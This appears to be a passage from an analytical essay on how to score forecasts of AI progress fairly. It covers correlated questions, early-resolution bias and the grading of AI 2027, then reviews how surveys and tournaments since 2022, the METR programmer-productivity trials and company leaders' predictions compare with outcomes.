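independent ones. Twenty questions with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 20/10.5, or about two. A thousand such questions are also worth about two. Even a correlation of 0.05 caps the value of any number of questions at twenty, far short of the 225 needed above. A forecaster's results on twenty benchmarks in the same year are therefore closer to one good or bad guess about the pace of AI than to twenty separate tests.

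Correlated questions also reward gambling. Suppose the answers to all twenty questions depend on whether AI progress speeds up this year, which has a 50% chance. A forecaster who honestly says 50% to everything scores 0.25. One who says 95% to everything scores 0.0025 if progress speeds up and 0.90 if it doesn't, and one who says 5% gets the opposite. Whatever happens, one of the two gamblers will rank first and the honest forecaster second. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who admitted choosing answers to maximise his chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each one.

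Their remedy is to test forecasters over several separate periods, with new forecasts at the start of each. Someone who bet everything on acceleration in 2025 and won has to bet again for 2026, and if they were only lucky, they will eventually lose.

### Counting the successes too early

A forecast that something will happen by a certain date can come true any day before then but can fail only at the deadline. A tally taken before the deadline therefore overstates the share of forecasts that succeed, which is known as early-resolution bias.

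Suppose someone names ten AI milestones and gives each a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. Three do arrive, in 2026, 2027 and 2029, so her probabilities were as good as anyone could ask. But at the end of 2027 only two questions have an answer, and in both cases the answer is yes. A critic could announce that everything she called unlikely has happened. Here is how she would compare with two other forecasters who each gave all ten milestones the same probability:

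| Probability given to each milestone | Brier score on the two settled by the end of 2027 | Brier score on all ten at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.57 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.25 |

The forecaster who said 90% looks brilliant in 2027 and turns out to be by far the worst of the three.

Real tallies have this problem. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, covered 41 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus about when something in AI would happen. Seven had resolved, six of them early. The other 34 were still open, and events that come sooner than expected are the first to appear in any such count, so the early resolutions don't necessarily mean that forecasters underestimated the pace of progress. The AI Forecast Ledger will have the same problem. It lists three of its six open forecasts as on track,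 and if those three came true before the others reached their deadlines, its hit rate would rise from 20% to 50%.

The bias favours whichever answer can be known first, which isn't always yes. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. It could resolve no at any time, and did in 2022, but it could not have resolved yes before 2026. They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could be known by the time of grading.

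Leaving out all the open questions wastes some information, though. If forecasters also give probabilities for earlier dates, a grader can score those. Suppose the forecaster in the example had spread her 30% evenly over five years. She would have given each milestone a 12% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and expected 1.2 of the ten by then. Two arrived. If her probabilities were right and the milestones independent, two or more would arrive about a third of the time, so the early arrivals are no reason to think her probabilities were too low.

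A survey whose forecasts all resolve on the same day avoids the problem. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* graded forecasts for the end of 2025, which missed in both directions. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the median forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. On the programming test SWE-bench Verified, forecasters expected 88% and the best model reached 81%. The median forecast for the mathematics test FrontierMath was 40%, close to the result of 40.7%.

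### A test case from October 2026

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts by several groups, including himself, with what had happened by 24 October 2026, and concluded what his title says. Many of the forecasts he used were still open:

| Forecast | Due | Position in October 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% of work tasks done with AI's help (most forecasters) | End of 2025 | 5.7% at the deadline | Settled: too low |
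| $38 billion annualised revenue for the largest AI company (*AI 2027*) | September 2026 | About $65 billion | Settled: too low |
| 32% on FrontierMath (Todd) | End of 2026 | 94% | Certain to be too low |
| 80% time horizon of 3 hours (most forecasters) | End of 2026 | Reached in April | Certain to be too low |
| 80% time horizon of 6 hours (Todd) | End of 2026 | On track, in his view | Open |
| $225 billion revenue for leading AI companies (Todd) | End of 2026 | Possibly too high, in his view | Open |
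| 12% of work tasks done with AI's help (Todd) | 2027 | Possibly on track | Open |
| 97% on FrontierMath (Todd) | 2030 | 94% | Open |
| AI solves a famous unsolved mathematics problem (median of AI researchers) | About 2054 | Apparently done, awaiting verification | Open |

The comparison has some early-resolution bias. A record score on a test can rise but not fall, so a forecast for the end of the year can prove too low in any month but too high only in December. Todd counts two of his own forecasts as misses and notes that both were much too slow, but a forecast that was too fast had less opportunity to be counted as a miss. His revenue forecast may still prove too fast.

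The bias is small for the forecasts due at the end of 2026, because only ten weeks remained, and it can't explain the size of the errors. FrontierMath was at 94% when Todd had expected 32%, and the score won't fall by December. The forecasts that were already due point the same way, although there are few of them.

The forecasts for 2030 and 2054 need more care, but we can learn something from them before their deadlines. Someone who expects a milestone in 2054 must also think it unlikely in 2026. If the AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 thought the chance was the same every year, their median of about 2054 implies a 4% chance by September 2026. Suppose the chance was 40% under a rival view, that AI was about to become very good at mathematics. If the solution holds up, the likelihood ratio is 10 in favour of the rival view, regardless of what happens between now and 2054.

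The bias would return if someone picked out this milestone because it came early. If the researchers had given each of twenty-five milestones a 4% chance of arriving this early, they would have expected about one to do so. A fair grader therefore has to list all the milestones, including those that haven't arrived, and compare how many arrived by October 2026 with how many the forecasts implied.

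Todd also describes the FrontierMath score as more than three years ahead of his forecast for 2030. The score is still three points short of the 97% he predicted, though getting that close in 2026 is almost as surprising as passing it. But this is the same surprise that made his forecast for the end of 2026 wrong, so it shouldn't count as a second miss.

### Grading *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027* contains many dated numerical predictions but few probabilities, so it can't be graded with a Brier score. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) instead estimated a pace multiplier, the speed of actual progress divided by the speed in the scenario. A multiplier of 0.5 means that AI is progressing half as fast as in the scenario.

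They don't give a formula in the post, but the natural method is to find when the scenario reached today's level, then divide the time the scenario took by the time that actually passed. OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion when they published the scenario in April 2025 and $500 billion six months later, in October. In the scenario, it reached $500 billion in June, after two months. That gives a multiplier of 2/6, or 33%. Lifland puts the valuation figure at 44% in comments published in Second Thoughts, so the group must have used somewhat different dates or a different calculation.

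For a test score, the actual gain can be compared directly with the predicted one. In the scenario, the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The best real model reached 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, which gives a multiplier of 19%. Direct comparison is misleading for anything that grows by doubling. If a quantity is predicted to double every four months but doubles every six, after a year it will have grown fourfold instead of eightfold. It will be at half the predicted level, but it will have doubled twice instead of three times, so its pace is 67% of the predicted pace.

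The 2025 predictions gave a multiplier between 58% and 66%, which Lifland and Kokotajlo round to 65%. They first combined the predictions within each category and then combined the categories. When they treated every prediction equally, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%.

The difference comes largely from computing power, which was the subject of seven of the fifteen predictions and had grown mostly on schedule. Suppose those seven had all come in at 100%, and the other eight, two in each of four other categories, at 50%. The average over predictions would be 73% and the average over categories 60%. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer to average over categories because they are most unsure how capable a given amount of computing power will make AI, not how much computing power there will be. That is a good reason, and they published the other figures too. Choosing the weights in April 2025,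 before anyone knew which method would make the scenario look more accurate, would have been better still.

They also had to decide what the scenario had predicted. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from their April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the graph they had shared, which contained an error. Since readers in 2025 saw the graph, a grader should score the forecast at 0.66. The 1.04 figure is useful for judging whether the model behind the scenario deserves attention now.

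The score for uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up the development of AI software, was 17%. In the comments on Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo explains that uplift had grown about as fast as the group expected, rather than a sixth as fast, but from a lower starting point. After publishing the scenario, the group decided that uplift in early 2025 had been smaller than they had thought.

Suppose the scenario had uplift rising from 1.20 to 1.40 in a year, and the group later decides that it actually started at 1.05 and rose to 1.23. Measured from the old starting point, uplift gained 0.03 of the predicted 0.20, a pace of 15%. Measured from the new one, it gained 0.18, a pace of 90%. The 15% figure combines an error about the starting level with an error about the growth. A scorecard should report the two errors separately, because a forecast that only started too high will run ahead of reality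 by a fairly constant amount of time, while one that overestimated growth will run further ahead every year.

The uplift figure also lowers the overall figure. If it was one of five categories that averaged 62%, the other four averaged 73%. Nobody can observe uplift directly, as Lifland says, so for this category the group was comparing one of its own guesses with another.

In a later note on the post, Lifland and Kokotajlo say that with more data, the pace looked more like 75% by July 2026. Todd gives a range of 70–90% from the group's fuller analysis. Some of the increase was real, since revenue moved further ahead of the scenario and Lifland said that valuation, at 44% in February, was about on schedule a few months later. Valuations tend to jump when a company raises money, so that grade depends a good deal on whether it is taken just before or just after a funding round. But the group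 also changed the list, dropping the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the slow SWE-bench result, and the computing predictions for late 2025. The rise from 65% to 75% therefore doesn't cleanly measure how much AI sped up.

The group converts these percentages into dates, so the choice of average moves the end of the forecast range by almost a year. In the scenario, AI takes over AI research over the course of 2027, or 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing both numbers by 0.65 gives late 2027 to mid-2029, which is the range in the post before an adjustment for slower growth in computing power and staff. Dividing by 0.75 gives August 2027 to the end of 2028, and dividing by 0.84, the median over single predictions, gives May 2027 to July 2028.

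Grading one's own forecasts creates a conflict of interest, especially where the wording leaves room for judgment. Lifland and Kokotajlo found most of the scenario's qualitative predictions on pace. They accepted one about coding agents that take instructions through office chat programs because they thought it was right in spirit, though they doubted that many people used agents that way. They also admitted some failures. In the scenario, the leading company was three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but they thought the real lead was two months at most. One reader objected that they hadn't named the leader, which makes even this grade hard to check. None of this looks dishonest, but a hostile grader might have marked the chat prediction as a miss, and only a second grader can show how much such choices matter.

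A multiplier near 1 would also have been weaker evidence than it seems. Another commenter on Second Thoughts argues that *AI 2027* tells two stories, in which AI improves along familiar lines until early 2027 and then takes over most white-collar work very quickly. People who reject the second story could have predicted much of the first, so the first coming true is only weak evidence for the second. Lifland expects some evidence for or against the second story to appear before early 2027, but thinks people will need to interpret it carefully.

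The forecasters' medians at publication, 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland, were later than the scenario's year of 2027, so a multiplier below 1 doesn't show that they were overconfident. Measured to the middle of each year, those medians correspond to average paces of roughly 70% and 35% of the scenario's. The measured pace of 65–75% is about what Kokotajlo's median implied and about twice what Lifland's did. By this measure, the early results suggest that Lifland was too cautious, though the comparison is crude because the hardest steps may come last.

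### A short procedure for a fair scorecard

1. Before looking at any results, list every forecast the person made on the subject during a stated period. If there are too many, pick some at random. Keep the original wording and dates.
2. Choose the grading date in advance. Score a forecast only if both a yes and a no could be known by then. For the rest, use any probability that the forecaster gave for the grading date, and otherwise list them as open.
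3. Use the probabilities that the forecaster stated. If there were none, report whether the event happened and how early or late it was, but don't invent a probability and calculate a score from it.
4. Report the Brier and logarithmic scores next to those of a default forecast, such as a continuation of the trend, on exactly the same questions. If the forecaster scores 0.18 and the default scores 0.24, she has removed a quarter of the default's error. A score of 0.18 alone could mean skill or easy questions.
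5. Group questions that depend on the same cause, such as several programming tests in one year, and give each group equal weight. Publish the unweighted result as well, and if the two differ much, explain which group is responsible.
6. Give a margin of error that allows for the correlation. With fewer than about twenty independent groups, it is usually too early to rank two competent forecasters.
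7. Have two people grade the forecasts separately, at least one of whom has no stake in the result and preferably doesn't know who made which forecast. Publish the cases on which they disagreed. The AI Forecast Ledger has two AI models check its verdicts blind, which can catch a misread source but won't help if the marking rule itself misstates what the forecaster claimed, so the forecaster should see the rule before anyone applies it.

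## How forecasts of AI progress made since 2022 have turned out

The largest test of AI forecasts so far began in the summer of 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In that contest and in several surveys since, most people underestimated how well AI would do on tests and how much money it would make. But experts badly overestimated how much AI would speed up experienced programmers, and company leaders have repeatedly predicted dates that were too early.

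### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were superforecasters and the rest were experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages, in which participants had incentives to forecast accurately and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer.

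Four of the answers concerned AI tests. MATH is a set of school competition problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and QuALITY tests whether a model understands long passages. The fourth was the gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
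|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Both groups thought all four results unlikely, and the superforecasters thought them very unlikely. The results were not independent, because all four depended on how fast language models improved. Multiplying the ratios as if they were independent would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. If any surge big enough to win Olympiad gold would also have produced the other three results, the four together are no stronger evidence than the Olympiad result alone, which favours the experts by 3.7 to 1. The right ratio is somewhere in between, probably nearer the low end.

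Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The superforecasters came closer on climate technology. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The tournament's results are therefore not evidence that people generally underestimate new technology.

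Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, assuming that nothing changes and extending the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. On the AI tests, however, assuming no change would have done very badly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average participant and one in the top sixth. There is weak evidence that the median beat assuming no change, but it did not beat extending the trend.

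Taking the median of several forecasts helps when their errors point in different directions. If three people guess 40, 60 and 80 and the answer is 60, the median is correct. But if the answer is 90, all three guesses are too low, and the median is off by 30 points. Taking the median could therefore do little about an error that nearly everyone shared, such as expecting language models to improve slowly.

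The organisers had also hoped to learn whose views on long-term dangers deserve more trust, but they found no significant link between how accurately people forecast over these three years and how much they worried about catastrophe by 2100. The tournament could easily have missed a modest link, because it had only 38 questions, many of them unrelated to AI. So far, though, the results don't support either the more worried or the less worried forecasters' views on extinction.

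Open Philanthropy analysed another tournament, which Metaculus ran with cash prizes, and found that its participants had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks too.

### When people who expected fast progress made the forecasts

AI Digest ran a survey asking for forecasts of where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Most respondents took AI seriously, so their forecasts help show whether the groups above did badly because they didn't take it seriously enough. Epoch AI worked with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project to analyse the 421 responses.

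AI Digest found most of the respondents through its newsletter and posts on X. Nearly three-quarters said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, though four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

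The last column of this table shows the actual rise as a percentage of the rise the median respondent predicted, so a figure above 100% means the median respondent underestimated the rise. The starting scores for the tests include results from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model announced in December 2024.

| Question | Start | Median forecast | Result | Actual rise / forecast rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
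| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is an expert's level) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 104% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 56% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, annualised | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 227% |
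| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 11% |

These forecasts of test scores were good, and far better than those made in 2022. They were furthest off on Cybench. Some respondents had argued that the test looked hard but had not extended the existing trend, and others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores in hacking.

On SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, respondents overestimated the score. They had good reasons to expect a high one, because companies tune their models for this test and scores on most tests rise quickly once they are above the lowest levels. Epoch AI was puzzled by the shortfall and doubted that faulty questions explained it, because it believed that only 5–10% were faulty. In February 2026, however, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that reject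 correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that solved every problem correctly might therefore score only about 84%, unless it had seen the expected answers in training, so the low score is weak evidence that respondents overestimated how capable AI would be.

Some forecasters also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On average, 81% of the ranges for the five tests contained the result, almost exactly the intended share, compared with 58% of the ranges for revenue. These results compare well with those of an online quiz by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, who asked his readers for ranges with a 90% chance of being right. On one question about programming contests, people gave such narrow ranges that no result could have fallen within more than half of them. Carlini saw the same overconfidence in people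 who expected AGI soon and in people who didn't.

The revenue forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9. Part of the error came from the starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue for August 2024. By December, the three companies' combined revenue (almost entirely from OpenAI and Anthropic) was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed revenue would grow two- to threefold a year. Threefold growth from the December figure would have produced only $19 billion, but revenue grew 4.8-fold.

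Forecasts of how OpenAI would rate its models' risks had mixed results. Respondents gave a 60% chance that its risk rating for hacking would rise, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for helping to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. All three rose. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% to every question, although three questions are too few to show much. The outcomes also depended on what OpenAI decided to announce, and it dropped a fourth category, persuasion, before anyone could settle the question about it.

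Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted test scores no more accurately than those who expected them later. Epoch AI notes that someone can expect fast progress on benchmarks and still expect a long wait for AI that replaces workers, because they doubt that benchmarks measure what matters. If someone predicted test scores well in 2025, their forecasts of 2026 scores therefore deserve some trust, but their forecast of when AGI will arrive deserves rather less.

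### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys scientists, economists, people in industry, superforecasters and members of the public about AI every month. Most of its questions are still open, but several near-term forecasts already look too low.

In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% within a few weeks, before the Forecasting Research Institute published the forecasts in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

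The size of the forecast's error is less certain than it looks. A reader commented on the post that the set had only 15 problems, so 14% means about two solved problems and 33% means five. When the panel answered, the best four models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 added two to those three. Todd gives a best score of 53% for the end of 2025, which would be eight problems. The test's makers also replace the problems regularly, and the best score on any set counts, so an easy set or a lucky run can only raise the final answer. The forecast was still much too low, since even 33% is more than double the expected 14%.

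The panel's forecasts for METR's 80% time horizon raise a different problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours. For the end of the year, the experts' median was 3.4 hours, the superforecasters' was 3.5 and the public's was 3. Before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. (Naam's figure for the same model, used earlier, is four hours.)

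The median expert also thought that AI would not reach an 80% horizon of eight hours until 2030. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December requires a doubling about every seven months. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours by the middle of 2030 requires 1.2 doublings in 42 months, or one every 34 months. The two medians therefore imply that progress will slow by a factor of about five after 2026. They may not describe any single expert's opinion, because the median answers to the two questions can come from different people. But anyone who accepts both numbers should be able to explain what will cause the slowdown.

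Superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028, two years earlier than experts did. Assuming AGI arrives this century, superforecasters expected it in 2047 and experts in 2050. Superforecasters' forecasts had been the furthest below the results on the AI questions asked in 2022, but they have since raised their expectations considerably. Over nine months, their average rating of how much AI will matter by 2040 rose by 0.39 on a ten-level scale, about twice the increase among experts.

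For one of LEAP's early findings, panelists predicted how the panel would later judge the pace of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported their answers as probabilities of the scenario itself, then corrected its text after a reader noticed the mistake.

### The researchers' survey, mathematics and Todd's comparison

In December 2024 Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Alexander (2026, *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*) counts 1,580 respondents and says most were academics without company ties, so company hype is unlikely to explain their answers. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent. Yet their median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054, and an AI apparently solved one in September 2026.

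Such opinions moved slowly in earlier surveys in the same series. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the researchers' median date for human-level AI moved from 2061, in a 2018 paper, to 2047, in the 2023 survey. It leaves open whether the researchers had learned from the progress in between or were following an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away. The habit can't be the whole explanation, because someone who always says "in twenty years" names a later date each time, and the researchers' date moved fourteen years earlier.

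Todd forecast progress in mathematics better than the researchers did, but he still calls himself "woefully off". He had put the chance of a comparable breakthrough by December 2027 at 7%. He hadn't expected AI to master FrontierMath so quickly, and he had thought there might be a wide gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea. He adds that AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October 2026. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted this, in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

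The solution to the famous problem still needs checking, which may take years. Even if it turns out to be wrong, the results on FrontierMath and the other problems would show that nearly everyone's forecasts for mathematics were too cautious.

In his October 2026 comparison of several groups of forecasters, Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Todd thinks company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. He admits that his own formal forecasts on the LEAP panel were "rushed". Several of the questions he uses are still open, which introduces the bias towards early successes described in the last section.

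He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or return to its old rate, so he often picked a number halfway between the two, but the faster progress continued. He had also thought about gains in test scores in percentage points. After a score had gone from 2% to 4%, he expected a similar step from 10% to lead to about 12%, when it actually leads to about 20%. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts have been more accurate since.

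### The trial in which AI made programmers slower

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report the clearest case of people expecting too much from AI in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large, well-known open-source projects for an average of five years, and paid them $150 an hour. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, mostly bug fixes and new features, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The tasks took two hours on average. A simulated coin flip decided whether the programmers could use AI for each task, after they had made their predictions.

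Before the work began, the programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Experts in economics, who had a detailed description of the experiment, predicted 39%, and experts in machine learning predicted 38%. AI increased the time by 19%, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards, the programmers still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

The economists expected a job that takes 100 minutes without AI to take 61 minutes with it, but it took 119. Their forecast was off by a factor of 1.95, almost the same as the error in the survey respondents' forecast of 2025 AI revenue, but in the opposite direction.

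The design avoided weaknesses of earlier trials, which had found large gains on artificial exercises or had counted lines of code, which AI can increase without getting more done. Here the programmers chose real jobs and defined them before random assignment, so producing longer code or splitting the work into smaller pieces couldn't inflate AI's measured benefit. The researchers also examined 143 hours of screen recordings and tested 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence for five and against six, and couldn't tell about the other ten.

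Becker and colleagues stress that the result applies narrowly. These programmers knew their projects extremely well, the projects had high standards, and fewer than half of the programmers had used the main AI tool before. A beginner on a small new project might have gained a lot from the same models. The trial also tested models from early 2025, so it isn't evidence that later ones wouldn't help.

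A second trial began in August 2025. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced working time by 18% for ten of the original programmers, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For 47 new recruits the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase, so both intervals include zero.

METR considers this data very weak evidence, partly because 30% to 50% of the programmers said they had kept some jobs out of the trial to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. Suppose AI saves 5% of the time on 70 jobs and 60% on another 30 of the same length. The saving across all 100 jobs is 21.5%, but if the programmers kept those 30 out, the measured saving would be only 5%. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low, though it had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which drove some people away regardless of how much AI helped them.

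The original forecast of a 24% time saving may thus have been right about programmers by the end of 2025. It was still wrong as a forecast, because the programmers were predicting their own results with the tools of early 2025, but this suggests that the error was partly one of timing. The programmers had just finished an average of about fifteen jobs each, some with AI and some without, and were still wrong about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down. That is a good reason to give little weight to polls that rely on self-reports, like Anthropic's on Slack.

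### Bold forecasts and missed dates

AI company leaders' forecasts also tend to be too early. The AI Forecast Ledger's list of misses includes Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei's forecast about code. In *There are no heroes in commercial AI*, Marcus adds that Amodei said in August 2023 that AGI would arrive in two to three years, a period that ended in August 2026. Marcus accuses both Altman and Amodei of quietly moving their deadlines when they miss them.

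In May 2026, Sam Altman said he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then than it had, and that he was "delighted to be wrong" (Axios, *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse*, 2026). In the same week, an Anthropic co-founder repeated his company's warning that AI might displace workers on a very large scale.

Todd is kinder to these leaders than Marcus is. He suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, one could have assumed six to eighteen months and done well. This rule is close to right for Amodei's claim about code if he meant Anthropic's own code, but not if he meant all code. It is much harder to apply to AGI, because allowing up to three times as long for a forecast of two to three years gives a final date between 2029 and 2032, and nobody could say before then that the rule had failed. The rule seems reasonable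 as a rough correction for near-term product claims, but people shouldn't use it to protect a large claim from criticism for a decade.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made similarly bold forecasts in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. In the first year, computing power and algorithms improved at about the rates he had projected. After two years, investment in computing had grown even faster than he expected, and AI models were doing well on tests of graduate-level office work. It is too early to tell whether AI will be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027, as he also forecast.

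He was most clearly wrong about competition. He expected freely available models to fade as American companies kept their methods secret, but Chinese companies went on releasing models that by some estimates were only three to six months behind the best, though others think the gap is much larger. Much of his advice on national security depended on that forecast. His good record on computing power doesn't make up for the error, because extending a curve requires different knowledge from predicting what rival companies and governments will do.

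### The pattern by type of question

| Type of question | Direction of the error | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores | Too low in 2022 and on LEAP; mixed and much smaller in the 2025 survey | 9.3% and 21.4% for the MATH result |
| Mathematical research | Far too low | A median of 2054 for something that apparently happened in 2026 |
| Revenue | Too low, by about half | $16 billion forecast, $30.4 billion earned |
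| Help for experienced programmers | Too high in early 2025, unclear since | 38–39% faster forecast, 19% slower measured |
| Growth and jobs | Most forecasters about right, some company leaders too high | Altman on entry-level jobs |
| Public concern | Too high | 2% forecast, about 0.6% found |

Superforecasters expected the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but Todd reports that it had passed $100 billion by July. Customers presumably pay because the products are useful to them, which suggests that AI does more than perform well on tests. But $100 billion is only about a third of one percent of annual US output, so revenue can grow much faster than expected without noticeably changing economic growth. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on growth or employment by now.

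The row on programmers rests on a single trial with 16 people, and the row on mathematical research rests mostly on a result that mathematicians haven't finished checking, so neither supports an exact correction. The underestimates of test scores are better established because they come from several groups over four years, but many of them reflect the same surprise about the pace of progress since 2024.

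### Should new forecasts go up?

Adding points to every forecast of a test score is the simplest correction, but it works poorly, as the 2025 survey shows. On the survey's four percentage-scored tests, the median forecasts missed by an average of 10.1 points. Someone who remembered the errors of 2022 and added 10 points to each forecast would have reduced the average miss only to 9.8 points. The forecasts for Cybench and OSWorld would have improved, but those for FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified would have got worse by almost as much.

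Those respondents had already adjusted to fast progress, and some had adjusted too far. Before o3 appeared, their median forecast for FrontierMath was about 30% below the eventual result. After o3 raised the score from 2% to about 25%, new forecasts were about 10% too high. Correcting the later forecasts upward because the earlier ones were low would have made them worse. The same applies to Todd's later forecasts if he really fixed his two mistakes at the end of 2025.

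The forecasts from the panel that expects an eight-hour horizon only in 2030 should probably predict faster progress, because they still imply an abrupt slowdown that few people have explained. The reason to revise them is their gap from the present trend, which one could have noticed without knowing the panel's record.

A correction to a forecast also has to keep the predicted score from exceeding 100%. Doubling a score works while the score is low, but doubling 60% gives 120%. Doubling the odds of a correct answer is safer because it allows for fast progress without predicting an impossible score. A model that gets 40% right has odds of 0.67. Doubling those odds raises its score to 57%, and doubling them again raises it to 73%. For a model at 90%, one doubling leads to 95%.

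When past errors came from doubting a trend, the best correction is to change the weight given to that trend. Suppose a forecaster gave a 40% probability to time horizons doubling every four months and 60% to every seven months. If a year's results are three times as likely under the faster trend, her odds on it should rise from 0.67 to 2, which is a probability of 67%. Starting from about three hours, the faster trend reaches roughly 25 hours a year later and the slower one roughly 10, so her new forecast will be higher than her old one would have been. If the next results fit the slower trend, the same calculation will lower her forecast again, which a fixed upward adjustment would not do.

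None of this applies to jobs or economic growth, where forecasters who expected AI to have little effect have mostly been right so far. When heads of AI companies have predicted that something would happen within six months, it has usually taken longer.

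## What forecasters and their critics should do after the result

People trust a forecaster more after a forecast comes true, and forecasters usually have an explanation when one fails. To decide how much trust to add and which explanations to accept, we have to recall what was knowable beforehand, which is difficult once we know the result.

### Skill and luck

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them how it had ended, giving different groups different endings. People rated the ending they had heard as more probable than people who hadn't heard it did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. This effect is called hindsight bias. In late 2024 the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in about 2054, yet AI's recent success in mathematics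 can already feel as though it was obviously coming.

Outcome bias is the habit of judging a decision by its result. In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked people to rate decisions such as a doctor's choice to perform a risky operation. People rated the same choice, with the same known risks, higher when the patient lived than when he died.

The political scientist Robert Jervis avoided this mistake when he reviewed American intelligence on Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war. He judged the agencies' conclusion both reasonable and wrong, according to an account quoted in Bet On It's *Superforecasting on Epistemic Bait and Switch*. He also found errors they could have corrected, though doing so would mainly have made the agencies less certain. Many reviews of failed AI forecasts should probably end the same way, with the forecaster deciding she should have said 70% instead of 95%.

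A successful forecast can also be luck. If 100 people guess five coin tosses, about three (100/32) will get all five right. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments first identified superforecasters, makes this point in a class published by Edge (2015), saying it was "statistically inevitable that someone was going to win".

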